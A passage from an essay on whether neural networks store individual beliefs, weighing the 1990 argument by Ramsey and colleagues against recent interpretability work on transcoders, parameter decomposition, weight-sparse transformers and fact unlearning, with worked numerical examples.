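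Systems with the same list of beliefs can also work differently. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes a proposition *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which makes a complete list of beliefs infinite. A network could store *p* and work out "*p* or *q*" when asked, or it could store both. It would have the same beliefs either way, but deleting *p* would remove both beliefs in the first case and only one in the second, which is the difference at issue in the example of Henry's nap.

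Rejecting the demand for propositions on these grounds would not make beliefs safe. If a network's real units are maps, or hundreds of small mechanisms that no sentence describes, then Ramsey and colleagues were right that it has no discrete states for individual propositions. Chalmers can still say that attributing beliefs to the network is useful, because he allows several good explanations of the same behaviour and does not require attitudes to be basic parts of the system. That defends belief roughly as Egan does, but it doesn't show that Clouseau has a separate belief about the hotel.

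The other objection is that the facts about a system may not determine which propositions it believes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises this objection to thought logging. It draws on the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that incompatible interpretations of a person could fit all the evidence equally well. A guest who stays away from the hotel may want a room and believe the hotel is closed, or may want to avoid the hotel and believe it is open. If nothing rules out such alternatives, a thought log records the interpreter's choices rather than facts about the system.

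Knowledge of a system's internal states should narrow the options considerably. The abstract is aimed mainly at theories on which a system's beliefs are those that best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Theories that tie a state's content to its particular causes and effects, which interpretability researchers can measure, leave less room for alternatives. But even complete knowledge of a network's insides may not settle what its states represent, because on the most popular theories of content that depends partly on the network's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person on a planet where another liquid plays the role of water thinks about that liquid rather than water, even if nothing inside her head differs from ours. Chalmers replies that interpreters can include facts about the system's environment, or describe the content in a way that doesn't depend on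 the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here".

This uncertainty applies to people as much as to networks, so it gives no reason to deny beliefs to networks in particular. It also casts more doubt on what an internal state means than on whether the state is discrete. Suppose Clouseau has two separable states, one about the hotel and one about the train, and only the first led him to think the butler was lying. Interpreters may disagree about whether that state represents the hotel as closed, as not open, or as having no guests, but they can still agree that it led to his conclusion and the other state did not.

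## Passing activations and lasting knowledge

Beliefs last while nobody is using them. Clouseau knew that the village hotel was closed before the butler mentioned it, and he will still know it when he is thinking about something else. People can also gain or lose one belief without gaining or losing much else. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to testing for either property because they decompose activations, whereas the 1990 argument was about knowledge stored in a network's parameters (its weights and biases).

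Suppose a dictionary has a latent for kangaroos. On a passage about train timetables, its activation is zero whether or not the network stores the fact that kangaroos are marsupials, so a zero does not distinguish an inactive belief from a missing one. When the latent fires, its activation is at best a passing thought, which is why Ramsey and colleagues refused to identify beliefs with activation patterns. The latent's direction lasts, but it shows only that the network can represent kangaroos. Two networks could share that direction even if one treated kangaroos as marsupials and the other as rodents.

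Language models weaken one part of the 1990 reply, the claim that a network has at most one activation pattern at a time. Attention layers can draw on the activations at every earlier position in a text, so thousands of patterns are available at once. If a user mentions that the keys are in the refrigerator and asks about them several pages later, the model will often answer correctly. Critics had complained to Ramsey and colleagues that Henry can record such a fact as soon as he hears it, while their networks would need extensive retraining. A language model can record the fact without changing any weights, and the user can remove it by deleting the sentence. But this memory ends with the conversation. Whatever a model knows about kangaroos before the conversation starts has to be in its weights.

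### Connections as stored propositions

The best reply for sparse features comes from the 1990 paper itself. Ramsey and colleagues allow that in some networks, single units or small groups stand for features. A strong positive connection between two such units might represent the proposition that "if the first feature is present, so too is the second". They do not apply this to Network A because its hidden units have no such meanings. If a dictionary supplies units with such meanings, the connections between those units are candidates for lasting beliefs.

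A connection from "kangaroo" to "marsupial" would exist whether or not the "kangaroo" latent was active, but it would have an effect only when the latent was active. This would provide the link that Egan's division between stored beliefs and beliefs in use requires. It would also allow for absent-mindedness. Ramsey and colleagues point out that someone can have long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom.

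Ordinary autoencoders do not supply fixed connections of this kind. If researchers train one autoencoder on the vectors entering an MLP layer and another on the vectors leaving it, the layer's nonlinear neurons still lie between the two sets of latents, so the effect of one latent on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this by modelling the layer itself. It has the same form as an autoencoder, with an encoder *E*, a decoder *D* and a sparsity penalty, but it is trained to predict the layer's output vector instead of reconstructing its input.

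Now take a latent *s* in one layer's transcoder and a latent *t* in a later layer's. When *s* has activation *a*ₛ, it adds *a*ₛ*d*ₛ to the residual stream, where *d*ₛ is its column of *D*. Latent *t* takes the dot product of the stream with *e*ₜ, its own row of encoder weights. The direct contribution of *s* to *t* at the same position in the text is therefore

*a*ₛ(*d*ₛ · *e*ₜ).

Only *a*ₛ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, apart from a rescaling that most models apply to the stream before each layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to separate what a circuit does on every input from what it does on a particular input. Effects that pass through attention still vary with the input, so attribution graphs for single prompts hold attention fixed.

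Suppose "kangaroo" writes the direction (0.6, 0.8), and "marsupial" has encoder weights of (0.5, 1.5) and a threshold of 1. The connection from "kangaroo" to "marsupial" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.5. When "kangaroo" is active at strength 1, "marsupial" receives 1.5 and fires at 0.5. When "kangaroo" is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the connection is still 1.5.

Some connections are meaningless. Suppose a latent for invoices writes (0.96, 0.28). Its connection to "marsupial" is 0.9, but nobody would say that the network represents invoices as marsupials. The two directions overlap only because the network has to fit many features into a small space. "Invoice" can't make "marsupial" fire by itself. But if a latent for violins writes (1, 0), its connection to "marsupial" is 0.5, so an invoice for a violin would give "marsupial" an input of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

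Large models have more dimensions, but they also have many more pairs of latents. Two layers with 100,000 latents each have 10 billion possible connections between them. If the latents' directions were random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, about 8,000 of those connections would exceed 0.1 by chance. A list of a model's strongest connections could therefore contain many that are only interference.

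Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring connections higher when their latents are often active together. This would remove the connection from invoices to marsupials, but the resulting list of stored propositions would depend on a sample of text as well as on the network's weights. The method would also give a low score to a genuine connection from "numbat" to "marsupial", because few texts about marsupials mention numbats.

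Even a genuine connection may not have the content of a belief. A connection from "kangaroo" to "marsupial" can be read as "if a kangaroo is present, a marsupial is present", which is close to the belief that kangaroos are marsupials. But "kangaroo" probably also has a strong connection to "Australia", and reading it the same way gives "if a kangaroo is present, Australia is present", which nobody believes. The connection would record that the two concepts go together, but not that kangaroos live in Australia. A network could record that relation by having a more specific target latent, such as one for living in Australia, or by binding the two concepts with a role. Otherwise, its connections are closer to associations than to propositions.

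Deleting one connection from the original network is also hard. In the transcoder, researchers can set the connection from "kangaroo" to "marsupial" to zero. To get the same result by changing what "kangaroo" writes, they would have to remove the part of its direction that "marsupial" reads, which changes (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, −0.1). If "Australia" has encoder weights of (1, 0.5), its connection from "kangaroo" falls from 1 to 0.25, so the network loses most of that association too. In a larger space, the damage would usually be much smaller. But related concepts tend to have similar directions, so other facts about kangaroos are most at risk.

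### Splitting the weights

Some researchers decompose the network's weights directly. The simplest part they look for is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction, *v*, and writes another, *u*. It turns the input *x* into *u*(*v* · *x*).

Suppose Henry's memory is a layer with two inputs and two outputs. "Keys" is the input (0.6, 0.8), and it should produce "refrigerator", (1, 1). "Umbrella" is (−0.8, 0.6), and it should produce "hall", (1, −1). The table shows each item's contribution to the weights and the sum of the two contributions, which gives the layer's weights.

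| | Weights into first output | Weights into second output |
|---|---|---|
| Part for the keys | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Part for the umbrella | −0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Whole layer | −0.2, 1.4 | 1.4, 0.2 |

Every weight in the layer mixes both items. But if we subtract the part for the keys, "keys" produces (0, 0) and "umbrella" still produces (1, −1). Henry has forgotten only where the keys are, although all four weights have changed. Ramsey and colleagues took the many widespread differences between Networks A and B as a sign that the added proposition had no part of its own. In this example, the differences are just as widespread, but the memory of the keys does have its own part.

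The same four weights could be split in many other ways, so a method needs a reason to prefer one. The methods developed since 2025 choose parts according to when the network needs them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three requirements from earlier work by Braun and colleagues. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple, meaning it involves few matrices and has low rank.

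The earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network into parts that are each as large as the whole network. It estimates each part's importance on an input from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, then keeps a fixed number of the most important parts and trains them to reproduce the network's output. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, its main faults are that it needs a lot of memory, its importance estimates are often poor, and researchers have to choose in advance how many parts to keep. Braun and colleagues tested it only on toy networks.

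Stochastic parameter decomposition uses rank-one parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents. A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's importance *g* on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1, and penalises both changes in the network's output and high values of *g*. A subcomponent can therefore have low importance only if the output stays much the same whether all, some or none of it is used.

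The researchers tested this on toy networks where they mostly knew which parts to expect. One was the network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. The method could use up to 20 subcomponents for the matrix that stores the features, but only five ended up with a non-negligible size, and these matched the five feature directions almost perfectly.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions, each of a different input number, with only 50 neurons. The method split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function and each using many neurons. These subcomponents remain after training, share neurons, and matter on some inputs but not others. Ramsey and colleagues had doubted that a distributed network could have parts like this. However, the subcomponents compute functions of a number and don't store facts.

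The same network shows that the correct split can be hard to know. For the weights leading out of the neurons, the attribution-based method had found about 100 parts. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that all acted together, effectively one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was a mistake caused by keeping the wrong number of parts, but they say they were unsure at first which answer to expect. For a language model, nobody has a list of the correct parts to check the results against.

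### Ten thousand parts of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Random ablations can miss combinations that break the network, so their method also searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and training penalises the damage. Another penalty discourages subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because a rank-one matrix can still combine several unrelated mechanisms.

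The search for damaging combinations helps to rule out lookup tables. A lookup table could have a separate set of weights for each training example and use only that set when the example appears. It would reproduce every output but, like the dictionary with one latent for each of Network A's sentences, reveal nothing about how the network works. If the other sets could also be partly or wholly present, however, they would interfere with the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their method avoids feature splitting for the same reason. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

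In their main decomposition, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the model, and about 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. This is evidence against a strong form of holism, according to which everything the network has learned takes part in every computation. The method assumes that a network has parts it doesn't always need, but it could have failed to find any.

The decomposed model predicted text almost as well as the original when all the subcomponents were present, but with the unimportant ones wholly or partly removed, it did only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training. Longer searches also found much more damaging combinations of removals. The average difference between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence (which is 0 when they are identical), rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching to 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues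 do not think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random interference in parts the network hardly uses, but they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One responds to the word "it", some respond to the start of an emoticon, and many help to close brackets, but none of these examples is a stored fact. The researchers also decomposed the weights that determine attention patterns, and found that most of these subcomponents were spread over several attention heads.

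The closest case involves the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. One pathway starts at "princess", passes through subcomponents that respond to women's names and words about women, and carries the information forward through attention. Removing one subcomponent on this pathway from the original model changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his".

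This pathway is also used for other women, so it is not just a stored belief that princesses are female, though it looks like one. The part specific to princesses is the vector for "princess", which lies partly along a direction that the first subcomponent reads. One subcomponent on the pathway is also active in unrelated contexts, including scientific ones, so deleting it would not be like forgetting one fact about princesses.

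The pathway does not work alone. Six subcomponents, four of them on this pathway, were enough to give "her" a probability of 90% when Bushnaq and colleagues removed all the others. But when they searched for the most damaging way to include some of the others, the probability fell below 0.05%. A graph that held up better under this test needed 150 subcomponents. They suggest that the six support the right answer without suppressing the pathways that favour other answers. So even a simple prediction depends on many subcomponents, though these are a small fraction of those in the model.

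In the same experiment, the subcomponents that carried information from "prince" in "The prince lost his crown" were less specific to one sex. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six subcomponents from the corresponding prince graph, the model predicted "his". The model seems to default to "his" unless something indicates a woman. If so, it may have a stored part behind its treatment of princesses as female but none behind its treatment of princes as male, even though the two beliefs have the same form.

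These importance scores also can't fully answer the question about Clouseau. If his beliefs about the hotel and the train are separate parts of the weights and either is enough for the inference, a decomposition that uses as few parts as possible can mark only one as important, even if he used the other.

### Networks trained to be separable

Another approach is to train a network so that its parts are easy to separate. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which most of the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a particular task. In one model trained on code, a few units detect an opening quotation mark and record whether it is single or double. Attention then copies this information to the end of the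 string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

The connections in these models come close to what Ramsey and colleagues described, because many of the units stand for something and few connections join them. They are also the network's own weights, so the analysis doesn't depend on whether a transcoder is faithful. But the 1990 argument doesn't cover networks trained to have separable parts, so these models are no more a counterexample to it than a semantic network is.

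Sparse models could still tell us something about ordinary networks. If separable models could do everything that ordinary ones do, distributed storage would be unnecessary for those abilities, and ordinary networks would be more likely to perform the same computations in a compressed form. However, the OpenAI researchers found that making the weights sparser reduced the models' abilities. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also reported preliminary results from using sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Until the two can be linked reliably, the sparse models show one way a network could close a quotation, but an ordinary network may do it differently.

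The measured size of a circuit also depends on the test, so comparisons need care. In the ordinary model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, predicting a closing angle bracket took 158 subcomponents under the test with damaging combinations, but only 14 when the researchers removed everything else. The OpenAI researchers held everything outside their circuits at its average value, which is closer to the easier test, so their circuits may look simpler than they would under the harder one.

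### Forgetting one thing

Researchers can try to remove knowledge with an autoencoder by suppressing a latent whenever the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it is more like preventing Henry from recalling where the keys are than making him forget. Successful edits of this kind are also weak evidence that the latents are the right units, because random dictionary directions did fairly well when Korznikov and colleagues tested fact editing.

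Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a small model in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. Setting the relevant latents to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. Suppressing a single latent made the model fail some biology questions and had little effect on other subjects. Suppressing several at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method that uses no autoencoder. The latents stood for topics in biology, so even the successful cases removed something much broader than a single belief.

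Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, came closer to removing one fact. They applied stochastic parameter decomposition to GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little text, the decomposition could produce the same answers through a new, smaller circuit rather than the model's own. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time during training, so that a new circuit could not depend on any one layer.

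The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". The researchers then removed the corresponding directions from the original weights. If *u* and *v* are the directions that a subcomponent writes and reads, both scaled to length 1, the change to the weight matrix *W* is

*W* → *W* − (*u* · *Wv*)*uv*ᵀ.

This removes only the part of the matrix that turns *v* into *u*. Removing one direction for Woods, or two for Bryant, made the model much less likely to name the right sport. It had little effect on the other athlete or on 100 sentences about other facts, such as where the Taj Mahal is.

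Of these experiments, this one is closest to Henry's nap, but the subcomponents may not be specific to sport. The decomposition used only two sentences, so a part that recognises the name "Woods" and a part that stores his sport would both be active in one sentence and inactive in the other. The test sentences that Christensen and Smith print are about other people and things. To show that the model had forgotten only Woods's sport, they would also need to test it on his nationality or age.

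In another respect, the change was narrower than forgetting a belief. When the researchers asked the altered model for the most famous athlete in golf, it still answered "Tiger Woods". They take this as a sign that they had removed only the link from the athlete to the sport, which fits other evidence that language models store the two directions separately. But someone who has forgotten that Tiger Woods plays golf can't name him as the most famous golfer. Egan's allowance for trivial consequences widens this mismatch, because someone who loses a belief should lose its trivial consequences too. If the network stores the fact once in each direction, removing only one of them removes less than Henry lost.

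Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a single subcomponent in their 67-million-parameter model that is active at the start of an emoticon. They changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, and measured how much the model's other predictions changed. They also trained small sets of additional weights to do the same thing. With 10 training examples, these weights disturbed other predictions less than the manual edit did in nearby text, but more in text generally. With 947 examples, they disturbed predictions less in both. The researchers say they chose an unusually easy case. The edit also changed a punctuation pattern rather than a belief.

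A fair test of Henry's kind of forgetting would start with a fact that the model can use in several ways. After the edit, the model should fail to use that fact even when the question is reworded or reversed, or when the answer to a different question depends on it. It should still be able to use other facts about the same subject, just as Henry still knows what his keys open. Christensen and Smith's edit fails when the question is reversed, and they do not report tests of other facts about Woods or Bryant.
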